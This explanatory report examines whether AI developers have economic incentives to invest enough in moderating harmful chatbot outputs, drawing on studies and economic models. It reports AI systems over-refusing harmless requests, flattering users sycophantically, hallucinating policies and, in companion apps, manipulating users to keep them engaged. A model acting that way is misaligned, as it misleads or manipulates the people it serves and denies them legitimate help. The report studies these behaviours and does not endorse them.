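# Incentives of AI developers to invest in moderating harmful model outputs

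## What is output moderation, and what would count as spending too little on it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write using patterns learned from their training text. Some of their answers cause harm. The company that trains a model, such as OpenAI or Google, is its developer. Output moderation is everything the developer does to prevent, block or correct the model's harmful answers, from choosing training text to using human reviewers. The developer decides how much to spend on moderation, but part of the harm falls on people who have no say in that decision.

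Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a race, religion or sex. For example, a model might assert that immigrants from a certain country are born criminals. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, as when an airline's chatbot describes a refund that the airline does not offer. Bias is systematically treating or describing groups or viewpoints differently without a relevant reason. In *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, Gahntz (2023) recalls the uproar when users found that ChatGPT would write a positive poem about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump.

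Another company, the deployer, often stands between the developer and the user. It builds a product or service on a model, usually one it buys from a developer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that offer their customers a chatbot. If a customer asks about cancelling a booking and the chatbot gives legal advice it shouldn't, the agency's reputation suffers. Both companies can pay to make that answer less likely. The developer can do more safety training, which improves the model for every agency, and the agency can train the model further on its own data.

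### One request, from training data to human review

OpenAI has described its moderation system in enough detail to follow a request through it, though a company's accounts of itself are a better guide to the system's design than to how often it fails. Suppose a user writing a wedding speech asks ChatGPT for jokes about the bride's Polish relatives. The result could be affectionate teasing or a string of ethnic insults.

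Developers filter training data long before anyone types the request. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company trained that model on more than ten trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, including text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It lists keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known ones, as ways to keep out illegal material, and it also applies a broader safety filter. The choice of data strongly affects what a model produces. In 2022, as Gahntz recounts, a YouTuber released GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the far-right message board 4chan. Its output was so reliably hateful that Hugging Face, the platform hosting it, blocked downloads. But no filter will find every ethnic joke in ten trillion tokens, and trying to remove them all would probably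 be a mistake, since a model that had never seen a slur would have trouble recognising one.

The next stage is post-training, which takes place after a model has learned to predict text and shapes how it answers users. Here the developer can teach the model to tease without contempt. Older safety training relied heavily on refusals. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the newer aim of being as helpful as possible within safety limits. It illustrates the difficulty with a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a Fourth of July party or building a bomb. A flat refusal fails the party planner, whereas a partial answer can help with the party without helping much with a bomb.

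Post-training affects every answer the model gives, but unevenly. Real use includes many unusual situations that no training covers, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). A model can also learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then give wrong answers in new situations. Long conversations are a known weakness. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of the safety training may degrade as messages accumulate, so a chatbot that first points a suicidal user to a hotline might much later give an answer its training should have ruled out. OpenAI has since worked on this problem, and in May 2026 it reported that summaries of earlier warning signs improved the safe-response performance of its default ChatGPT model by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

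OpenAI, the deployer if there is one, and the user also give the model standing instructions, which OpenAI ranks in a "chain of command". OpenAI's hard rules come first, and neither deployers nor users can override them. Below these are defaults that deployers and users may change. For example, there is a default against abuse, but a user who asks to be roasted should generally get a roast. The wedding guest can therefore ask for sharper jokes, and a deployer running a family-events app can insist on milder ones. Instructions are quick to rewrite, but they work only as far as training has taught the model to follow them. OpenAI presents its Model Spec, the public document that contains the rules, as a target its models do not yet fully meet.

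Classifiers are separate models that score text for harm. OpenAI offers one to deployers free of charge. It can score both the request and the answer from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories. The hate category covers contempt for people of a particular nationality, for example, while contempt for chess players counts as harassment. Deployers decide what to do about a high score. In ChatGPT itself, the usual result is a warning or a blocked response, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

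The main value of an output classifier is that it can catch harmful answers that training failed to prevent. But it also misses some harmful texts and flags some harmless ones. When OpenAI tested six of its models as classifiers on two public test sets, their F1 scores ranged from about 76% to 83%. F1 combines recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches, with precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful. If both were 80%, the classifier would miss one in five harmful texts, and one in five of its flags would be wrong. It can flag even a polite refusal that discusses the thing being refused.

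Speed is a further problem. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that, for some subjects, the company first runs small, fast classifiers tuned for high recall, then passes anything they flag to a slower reasoning model that applies a written policy. Sometimes the slower model runs alongside the conversation so that the user does not have to wait for it. Deployers who use the free classifier must also choose whether to make users wait. If they stream an answer word by word, the scores arrive only once the answer is complete, when the user has already read it.

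Account enforcement and human review mostly come too late to stop a harmful answer. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, filed under the European Union's Digital Services Act for 2024, describes an automated system that counts each account's violations, sends warnings and can cut off repeat offenders. People usually review violations that could get an account terminated. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) adds that reviewers read flagged conversations in context and that users can appeal. OpenAI says there that it also tries to stop banned users from opening new accounts and notifies the police of imminent and credible threats to others. Human reviewers are better than automated scoring at distinguishing a clumsy joke from a campaign of abuse, but they see only what a classifier or a complaint brings to them. In August 2025 OpenAI described the reviewers who handle plans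 to harm others as a small team, while that October its *Model Spec* (2025) referred to systems that interact with hundreds of millions of users.

### How this differs from moderating social media

In its older and narrower sense, content moderation is the review and filtering of user-generated content to enforce a platform's rules, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) define it in *Guardians and Offenders*. Facebook, for example, can only react to what its users write, by deciding whether a post stays up. A chatbot company has far more control because its own system writes the text, and the company can change what that system tends to write. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argues that this control is likely to make moderation significantly more effective for generative AI than for social media.

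The essay *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, points out how much social media companies learned from the behaviour of crowds. A misinformation classifier could rely almost entirely on how fast and in what pattern people reshared a post, rather than on its words. A conversation between one user and one chatbot produces no resharing data. The company can still look for patterns across accounts, but it has to rely much more on the text.

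Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, also observes that generative AI companies tend to moderate before the user sees anything, and mostly out of sight, while platforms tend to act after a post is up, for instance when someone reports it. Moderating first is how training and refusals work, but this is less true of output classifiers. According to *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, most teams show the answer while the check is still running, assuming that most answers are fine.

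No human reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, and often nobody else reads it afterwards. Some readers of a hateful social media post will complain about it, but a chatbot's user may have wanted a hateful answer, or may not realize that an answer is false. Outsiders therefore see little of the harmful output that a developer fails to stop, and the developer may not see much more.

### False and biased answers

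None of the 13 categories in OpenAI's classifier covers false statements or bias, probably because both are hard to detect from the text alone. An invented refund policy reads exactly like a real one, so the text gives a classifier little evidence that the policy is false. Bias is even harder to find in a single answer. The poem praising Biden was unobjectionable on its own, as was the refusal to write one praising another politician, and the bias was apparent only when the two responses were compared.

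Developers therefore reduce hallucination and bias mainly through training and product design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats hallucination as a property of the model. OpenAI reran conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported factual errors and found substantially fewer errors than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can also train a model to say when it does not know. As an example of product design, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes how ChatGPT links to its sources inside the answer when it searches the web, which lets a doubtful user check. All of this costs money and prevents harmful answers, even though it doesn't look like moderation on Facebook. Counting only filters and reviewers would miss most of what a developer does about false statements.

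The former Meta employee goes further and argues that most of the safety budget should go to training, with output filters as a last resort. The author now works at Forum AI, whose business is largely in training, which is a reason to discount the argument somewhat. The advice still seems sound for hallucination and bias, because filters do little to catch them. The argument is weaker for hate speech, since a filter can recognise much of the harm from the text alone.

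### A definition of underinvestment

A developer spends too little on moderation when one more dollar would prevent more than a dollar of harm, counting harm to everyone. Once an extra dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm, the money would do more good elsewhere.

Suppose a developer spends *x* million dollars a year on moderation, and the expected harm from its model's answers is 100/(1 + *x*) million dollars. With no spending, the expected harm is $100 million. The first million spent halves it, and each further million reduces it by less than the one before. Tsoy uses a curve of the same family, reasoning that the accident rate falls as a power of the amount of safety training data, and notes that Gordon and Loeb proposed an identical form in 2002 for the risk of security breaches.

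The total cost to society is the spending plus the remaining harm, *x* + 100/(1 + *x*). One more dollar of spending prevents 100/(1 + *x*)² dollars of harm, which equals one dollar when *x* is 9. A developer that bears all the harm itself, through lost customers, damages or fines, will therefore choose to spend $9 million. The remaining harm is $10 million, so the total cost is $19 million. Because some harm remains even at the right level of spending, a news report of one vile chatbot answer does not prove underinvestment.

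If the developer bears only a quarter of the harm, it will minimise *x* + 25/(1 + *x*) and so spend 4 million. Harm is then 20 million, of which 15 million falls on other people, and the total cost to society rises to 24 million. Another dollar of spending at this point would prevent four dollars of harm but save the developer only one. Spending 9 million would raise the developer's own costs from 9 million to 11.5 million, so it has a financial reason to underspend even if nobody in the company is callous.

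| Share of harm the developer bears | Spending ($ million) | Remaining harm ($ million) | Total cost to society ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 6.1 | 14.1 | 20.2 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| 1% | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

On these numbers, the loss to society is small when a developer escapes half the harm, but it then rises very fast and is large when the developer escapes nearly all of it. Much therefore depends on the size of that share. Harm that falls on people other than the one who decides is an externality, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that companies will have less reason to invest in safety where harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Its example is a system that makes fake intimate images, whose victims are not the company's customers. The share probably also differs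 by type of harm, since a false refund policy angers a customer who can leave, while a hateful leaflet written for a willing user hurts people who never used the product.

More moderation is not always better, because over-refusal, which means declining or blocking a harmless request, also harms users. It leaves the wedding guest without a speech and might deny a nurse something more important. Suppose that each $1 million spent on moderation also blocked harmless answers worth $3 million to users. An extra dollar of spending would then have a total cost of four dollars and would have to prevent four dollars of harm to break even, so the best level of spending would fall from $9 million to $4 million. The developer that bears a quarter of the harm already spends $4 million if it ignores the users it wrongly turns away.

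Developers can soften this trade-off by spending more to make moderation accurate. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Strict moderation, by contrast, can cost almost nothing. The image generator Midjourney tried to prevent sexualised pictures by banning a list of anatomical words, and Gahntz notes that a user who typed "cervix" got no image. A developer that relies on such a list may be blocking too much while spending too little.

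## What does moderation cost a developer, and what does it bring in?

A developer pays for the wages and computing that moderation requires, and it can lose revenue when users go elsewhere after a refusal. Moderation also brings in customers who would never buy an unmoderated model. The direct costs are the easiest to quantify, and most are small.

### Labelling, checking and reviewing

A classifier learns to recognise hate speech from labelled examples. In late 2021, OpenAI bought such labels from Sama, an outsourcing company with staff in Kenya, under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine investigation, describes how about three dozen workers labelled passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector, which it later built into ChatGPT.

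Sama received $12.50 an hour. Perrigo reported that the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 of this. Sama said they received $1.46 to $3.74, and that the rate also covered premises, benefits and supervisors. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. If OpenAI paid the full rate for each labeller's time, each labelled passage cost it between 45 cents and $1.60.

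That is very little for a company that was reportedly discussing a $29 billion valuation when the story appeared. The labels cost the same however many answers the classifier checks, so a large developer pays much less per answer than a small one.

All four workers TIME interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a passage he had read. Sama, which disputed their complaints about counselling, cancelled the contracts eight months early. Most of the team then moved to lower-paid work, and some lost their jobs. These harms are an externality of moderation, so a developer that looks only at its invoices will overlook them.

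Models can now do much of this labelling. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used a small OpenAI model to label which chatbot answers were refusals, at about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations. Per item, that is more than a thousand times cheaper than the Kenyan labels. But spotting a refusal is much easier than some of the tasks Sama's staff faced. One of them had to ask OpenAI whether a story in which a rape victim begins to reciprocate counted as sexual violence. Even on refusals, Kireyev's main labelling model and a second one agreed only 89% of the time. People are probably still needed to label the hard cases and check the models' labels.

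The same 30 cents gives a rough estimate of what it costs to run a classifier on live traffic. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, having a small language model read one answer in each would cost $30,000 a day, or about $11 million a year. Checking every answer in a long conversation would cost several times more. Checking answers instantly might too, since Kireyev used a batch service that returns its results later. The cost could also be lower, because a developer running its own model doesn't pay list prices and a specialised classifier can be much smaller. Either way, the cost per answer is a small fraction of a cent, which helps explain how OpenAI can afford to give its classifier away.

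Human review is more expensive, and its cost depends largely on the number of false alarms, because reviewers mostly see what a classifier has flagged. *Our Approach to Child Safety*, from the video-model company Runway, says that staff check every flagged item by hand. In 2025 they sent 516 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material.

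Suppose a classifier checks a billion answers, of which 10,000 are seriously harmful. It catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. Reviewers then receive 8,000 harmful answers and about a million false alarms, so precision is below 1%. At the prices OpenAI paid in Kenya, reading them all would cost between about $450,000 and $1.6 million. If the developer improves the classifier so that it still catches 80% of the harmful answers but wrongly flags only one harmless answer in ten thousand, precision is still only about 7%, but the reviewers' workload falls by almost 90%. The savings in wages can therefore cover the cost of improving precision, and fewer users are wrongly blocked.

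Review work can also arrive in bursts. On one day in 2023, the same clearinghouse received a million reports because of one viral meme, according to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers. Staff coped only because software could group the copies. That method would fail on a million different generated images. The 43 safety experts in the study's workshops hoped generative AI would also help defenders, by detecting more of the material automatically and sparing moderators some of the strain.

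### What a refusal costs

The indirect costs are harder to measure because developers rarely learn why a user left. Researchers have made some progress by studying how people react to refusals.

Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a request, see answers from two models and choose the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. He identified refusals using a classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled answers. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, and 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Technical refusals, such as a model saying it had no access to current prices, won 16% of the time.

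Part of this penalty comes from refusing harmless requests. OpenAI's moderation classifier did not flag 70% of the requests that models had refused on ethical grounds, some of which were for light-hearted jokes or tips on cheating in video games. Refusals won somewhat more often when the classifier had flagged the request (11% against 7%). For requests flagged as hate the figure was 17%, though from only 41 cases. Wording also mattered, with longer refusals winning more often. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that people reacted worst to flat refusals and least negatively to partial answers. OpenAI's move from refusals to partial answers therefore makes commercial sense, and it also helps people with legitimate questions about risky subjects such as fireworks.

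But Arena votes are weak evidence about revenue. Voters pay nothing, and they are shown a rival model's answer, which a ChatGPT user who was refused would have to look for. Pasch also warns that people who visit such a site may not resemble ordinary users.

Kireyev gets closer to what a developer cares about by measuring whether users send another message after a refusal. People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the answer, so simply comparing refused users with answered ones would overstate the effect of refusals. Because models write with some randomness, a model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one more or less by chance. Kireyev compares what users do next in such cases, where the difference can be attributed to the refusal. For one model, Koala-13b, this correction shrank the apparent drop in users sending another message from 21 percentage points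 to 3.

The study covered 15 models in two public collections of conversations. Of the 13 cases with enough data, seven showed a clear loss, ranging from about 3 to 17 percentage points, and six showed no clear effect. The largest loss was 17 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and the January 2024 version lost 10. GPT-4o lost nearly 8 points among general users but only 3 in a sample weighted towards risky requests. In that sample, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal by GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated or escalated the request. Users who keep trying count as engaged, but they may add to a developer's computing costs without bringing in any revenue.

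The total loss may be modest even if the loss per refusal is large. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals made up 2.7% of all answers. If each one reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, between one and five conversations in a thousand would end early because of them. This estimate is only an order of magnitude, because the figures come from different sites, the models are old, and Kireyev warns against applying the effect sizes to consumer products. An abandoned conversation also doesn't necessarily mean a cancelled subscription. A company whose users often want risky content would have far more refusals than the Arena did.

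When a user leaves, a less strict rival may benefit. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) modelled users' choices on the same Arena website. Proprietary models refused more than open-source ones but still held larger market shares, because their answers were better. The weaker open-source models competed mainly for risky requests. This suggests that a developer with a strong model can be strict and still hold a large market share, while one with a mediocre model has more reason to compete by being lax.

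Users also tend to dislike abstention, meaning that a model says it does not know instead of guessing. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of true answers and hallucinations, and most of them also saw refusals to answer. People liked true answers best, hallucinations second and refusals least, even though they rated hallucinations as less accurate than true answers. An explanation made an occasional refusal more acceptable but did not significantly help when refusals were frequent. Yet people's overall rating of the system was about the same whether it refused or not, except among those who most disliked uncertainty. A model trained on ratings of single answers would therefore learn to guess, whereas a developer that asked people whether they liked the product overall would find little reason to train it to guess. The participants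 also did not have to rely on the answers, and someone who has missed a flight because of a hallucination might rate it differently.

### Toxicity and flattery as attractions

Harmful content can hold people's attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They persuaded 742 people to install a browser extension, which for six weeks secretly hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of them. The extension hid anything with a toxicity score above 0.3, meaning that an estimated 30% or more of readers would find it abusive. That removed 7% of what the group would have seen.

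The group spent 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer adverts there. They saw 6% fewer adverts on Twitter and spent more time on sites the extension did not change, such as Reddit. The estimated loss of advertising revenue was $440 in total, or about 60 cents per participant, which is small for one person but would be large across billions of users. A second experiment, with 4,120 people, found that toxic posts made readers more likely to open the comments. Some evidence also suggested that people wanted more money to read another hateful post than another neutral one. People can therefore click on things they would rather not have seen, and a company that measures only clicks will mistake those clicks for enjoyment.

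Little of this carries over directly to chatbots. Toxic posts attract attention partly because people can read other people's arguments in the comments and take sides, which they can't do in a private conversation with a chatbot. Another difference is that an advertising platform earns more when users stay longer, whereas a chatbot company that charges a fixed monthly fee spends more on computing. The chatbot company gains from the extra use only if it makes subscribers less likely to cancel. The findings would matter more for a chatbot that depended on advertising.

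Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a closer match. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Some used a version made about as sycophantic as commercial models, and the rest used a less sycophantic one. People who talked to the sycophantic version were 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. A separate experiment with invented quarrels gave similar results. The version Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in all.

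Senior author Dan Jurafsky says in Stanford University's account of the research (2026) that users know models flatter them. Evidently this doesn't deter them. The other person in a user's quarrel, who may never get an apology, isn't a customer and has no way to complain to the developer.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have few incentives to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. That goes a little beyond the evidence. Participants said after one conversation that they would come back, but nobody checked whether they did, or whether they would pay. Users might tire of flattery after a month, and someone who loses a friend by following a chatbot's advice might well stop asking for it. Still, this is the most worrying of the experiments for a developer's incentives, because users prefer the harmful behaviour itself. With refusals, by contrast, a developer can keep users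 happier by being more accurate.

### What moderation earns

Moderation made chatbots possible to sell. GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, could already write well, but Perrigo notes that it was hard to sell because it was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. The first few million dollars a developer spends on moderation therefore probably earn it a great deal. Once the model no longer embarrasses ordinary customers, the commercial return on further spending may drop quickly, even if the harm to other people doesn't drop as fast.

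Business customers have the clearest reason to pay for moderation. A bank or airline with a chatbot on its website gives every answer under its own name, like the travel agencies in Tsoy's example. It can also test several models before it signs a contract and write its requirements into that contract, which an individual user cannot do. But businesses mostly care about harm that could affect them, so a company that wants misleading product reviews would not object to a model that writes them.

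The evidence that advertisers discipline platforms is mixed. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many advertisers voiced concern about where their adverts would appear. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues note that the average price of a thousand advert views there fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then recovered to $2.23 in 2024. They take this as a hint that advertisers respond only weakly to toxicity. This is weak evidence, because the price does not measure how many adverts the company sold.

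App stores and payment companies can cut off a product's income. Apple removed the blogging site Tumblr from its App Store in November 2018 after images of child abuse got past the site's filters, and Tumblr banned adult content within weeks. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub in December 2020 over similar material. Such threats give a developer a strong reason to meet the required standard but no reason to exceed it. They also tend to concern sexual content and child safety, so they give developers little reason to stop a chatbot from inventing facts or treating one group worse than another.

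Investors sometimes react to bad answers too. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023, after an advert for its chatbot Bard turned out to contain a false claim about a space telescope. The error alone doesn't explain the loss, because Microsoft had announced its own AI search engine the day before and investors were probably judging whether Google had fallen behind. The episode shows that a public error can matter most when customers and investors are comparing rivals.

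Companies that supply moderation can also lose business over bad publicity. Perrigo recounts that a Lufthansa subsidiary stopped working with Sama after TIME reported in February 2022 on the conditions of Sama's Facebook moderators. Sama later gave up content moderation. To avoid similar publicity, a developer has to pay for better working conditions or, more cheaply, keep its suppliers out of public view.

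Moderation's effects on insurance and recruitment are harder to value in money. An insurer could in principle charge a careless developer more, but only if it could tell careful moderation from careless, and only for harms the developer would otherwise have to pay for. Some engineers will turn down a company whose model is known for racist outputs. This might matter even if only a few do, because a few researchers can be worth a great deal to a developer.

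### Selling to businesses and selling companionship

The costs and returns of moderation depend heavily on who the developer's customers are. Consider a hypothetical company that earns $100 million a year selling customer-service chatbots to banks and is considering a stricter filter that costs $1 million to run. The company would lose perhaps only $500,000 from reduced use, because banks don't want their chatbots discussing sex or politics anyway. Fewer scandals would save it $3 million in contracts, for a net gain of $1.5 million.

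The other company sells a virtual girlfriend or boyfriend. Its users pay for warmth and often for sexual conversation, so sycophancy is close to being the product, and a refusal spoils what they came for. If the filter drives away $4 million in subscriptions and prevents $500,000 in losses from bad publicity, the company is $3.5 million worse off. These numbers are invented, but it is plausible that moderation would lose money for this company and make money for the first. Kireyev describes companion and role-play apps as places where users often submit risky content and meet refusals, and cites experiments in which emotionally manipulative goodbyes from companion apps kept users talking after they had tried to leave.

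Many companion apps are deployers, and Kireyev points out that they cannot adjust how often their model refuses. But they can switch to a more permissive model, which puts some commercial pressure on the developer too.

Selling to businesses can lead developers to moderate less. Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) found that major chatbots' public websites consistently moderated more than the programming interfaces through which the same companies sell to businesses and software developers. A bank may want a very cautious chatbot while a publisher of crime novels wants a permissive one, so a developer serving both has reason to sell a looser model and let each customer tighten it. The bank will pay for the tightening because its own reputation is at stake, but a companion app can buy the same model and leave it as it is.

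## When does profit lead a developer to spend too little?

Customers, liability and regulation keep most products reasonably safe. A carmaker that sells faulty brakes loses customers, has to compensate the people it injures and gets into trouble with regulators. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that the same pressures push AI companies towards safety, but probably less strongly. All three were at OpenAI at the time. They mostly assume that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, but they use the assumption to show how bad things could get.

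Customers can only reward safety that they can see, and few people can judge a complex machine-learning system, just as few can judge the software in an aeroplane. They could wait to find out which products go wrong, but by then the harm has happened. Customers also pay only for their own protection. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) gives a formula in which the most a user will pay is the value of the product minus the harm the user expects to suffer personally, so harm to anyone else does not lower the price.

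Victims must be able to show which company harmed them to hold it liable. If chatbots make everyone trust online sources a little less, nobody can sue over it. Askell and colleagues also note that a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has little reason to distinguish between a harm that would bankrupt it and one ten times larger.

Regulators need to know how risky a system is, but often even the developer does not know. A regulator that guesses may be too strict or too lax, and a company that dislikes the result may move abroad. There was very little AI law in 2019. The European Union has since passed its AI Act, but risk is still hard to measure.

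Competition can reduce safety spending further when being first to market is worth a lot. Suppose one company cuts its safety testing to gain a month, and its rivals do the same to catch up. They all finish in the same order as before, but with riskier products. Unlike a price war, this kind of race harms customers. Drug companies also gain by being first, and Askell and colleagues think they avoid such a race mainly because regulation, liability and customers already make failures expensive. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. It finds only limited evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

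All this assumes that being first is a real advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and see what customers want. Economists have since modeled mathematically when profit leads to too little safety, and their conclusions differ a good deal.

### Who pays when one company builds on another's model

Tsoy's model is the closest to output moderation. It deals with ordinary failures such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, and it treats safety as something companies buy in the form of training data. One developer sells access to its language model to several competing deployers, in this order:

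1. The developer decides how much safety data to train on.
2. It bargains over the fee with each deployer separately.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell, and compete for customers.

Accidents cost the deployers money through lost reputation or fines, and more safety data reduce these costs with diminishing returns. The developer's data help every deployer but are less relevant to each one's business than its own data. The developer's *n* examples are worth *n*^ρ of a deployer's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, 25 of the developer's examples are worth five of the deployer's. The language model's existing safety counts as one example, so the developer pays for *n* − 1.

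A deployer adds data until one more example would cost more than the accidents it prevents. Tsoy calls the total at that point *k*_m. The developer's data contribute *n*^ρ toward this total, so the deployer adds the remaining *k*_m − *n*^ρ examples, or none if the developer's data already reach *k*_m.

While the deployers are still adding data, the developer's work simply replaces some of theirs. Its value to them is the money they save. With *m* deployers, the industry as a whole does best if the developer keeps adding data until one more example costs as much as it saves all of them together. But the developer collects only part of that saving. By the time it bargains over the fee it has already spent the money, and it gets a share φ of the gain, which represents its bargaining power. If deployers pay a fixed subscription, the developer chooses

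*n*_s = (*m* · φ · ρ · λ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ)),

where λ is what an example costs a deployer and λ_p is what it costs the developer. The industry's best level is the same formula without φ.

With ten deployers, φ and ρ both at 0.5 and equal data costs, the developer chooses a level of 2.5², or 6.25, while the best level for the industry is 5², or 25. The deployers as a group would pay for the difference, but each bargains alone, and this bargaining doesn't lead the developer to supply it. These figures hold if the deployers would still add their own data at the higher level, which requires *k*_m to be above 5.

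In this example, the developer's underinvestment raises the industry's costs without making the chatbots less safe. Suppose *k*_m is 6. When the developer chooses 6.25, its data are worth 2.5 examples to each deployer, and each deployer adds 3.5. When the developer chooses the industry's best level, its data are worth 5, and each deployer adds 1. Both add up to 6, so the chatbots are equally safe, but the industry pays for about 40 examples in the first case and 34 in the second. The extra spending is wasted because ten companies separately do work that one could have done for all of them.

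The product is less safe when no deployer makes up for the developer's underspending. In Tsoy's model, this can happen if deployers lose so little from accidents that they add no data, so the product's safety depends on the developer's choice. The developer still collects only part of the gain from a safer model, which reduces its spending. Competition among deployers has the opposite effect, because it makes each of them willing to pay more for a safer model. The developer is most likely to spend too little if it has weak bargaining power and its deployers hardly compete.

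The type of fee also matters. If deployers pay for each word fragment the model processes, every sale costs them more and they lose some customers to rivals. If customers see the deployers' products as moderately interchangeable (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), giving the developer a dollar through such a fee costs a deployer about $1.23. That leaves less to share, so the developer's choice falls from 6.25 to about 4.1.

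Deployers, by contrast, can spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals, which doesn't increase the group's profit. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to ten deployers with moderately interchangeable products, assuming that doubling the safety data halves the preventable cost of accidents.

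| Aim | Best safety target (100 = highest joint profit) |
|---|---|
| Highest joint profit | 100 |
| Highest joint profit plus customers' gains from cheaper products | 194 |
| Each deployer's own profit (what happens) | 200 |
| As in the second row, but also counting harm to customers equal to the deployers' own accident costs | 265 |

The deployers aim for twice the level that would maximise their joint profit, which is almost exactly the best level once customers' gains from lower prices are counted. But the deployers spend too little if accidents also harm customers as much as they cost the deployers, and nobody compensates the customers. Tsoy includes this harm only in an appendix, not in the main model. Harm to people who never use the product would raise the best level further.

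The main model also assumes that the developer isn't liable for accidents and loses no reputation over them. This is doubtful for a company as well known as OpenAI, whose name appears in news stories about its model no matter who built the app. Another appendix covers the case where the developer is liable. If the law moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match and nobody's safety spending changes. If the law adds new liability, spending rises as long as training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, the added liability mainly makes the whole business less profitable, which can reduce spending.

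Tsoy argues that having several developers would not change these results much. Deployers could threaten to go elsewhere, so fees would fall, but safety spending would stay the same. This argument is less convincing for companion apps, because every deployer in the model loses money from accidents and wants fewer of them. The model also assumes that more safety data never make a product less useful, so it doesn't account for users who leave after a refusal.

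### How a weak rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a government could make products less safe by requiring deployers to meet a safety standard, which it might do if developers are tempted to leave safety to them. In the paper's model, a developer works on a product first, then a deployer improves it, and they share the revenue. Both can improve the product's performance and its safety. Each company's cost rises with the square of its own contribution, so doubling a contribution quadruples its cost.

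In their simplest example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the companies split equally. Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25 units of safety, so the product has 0.5 units in total. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625 on safety, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the government requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4 and makes only the deployer responsible. The product already exceeds this, but the developer can now contribute nothing, because the deployer will have to reach 0.4 alone. The developer receives half of 0.4, which is 0.2, and spends nothing, so it is better off than before. The deployer spends 0.16 to receive 0.2, which is still better than leaving the market. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect.

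Laufer and colleagues prove that such a rule exists in every version of their model with these rising costs, provided that both companies would have invested in both performance and safety without it. Rules for both companies can work much better. If the developer must contribute at least 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's gain from it rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. An informal agreement would not have achieved this, because once the developer had contributed 0.5, the deployer would have earned more by adding only 0.25 than by adding the remaining 0.5.

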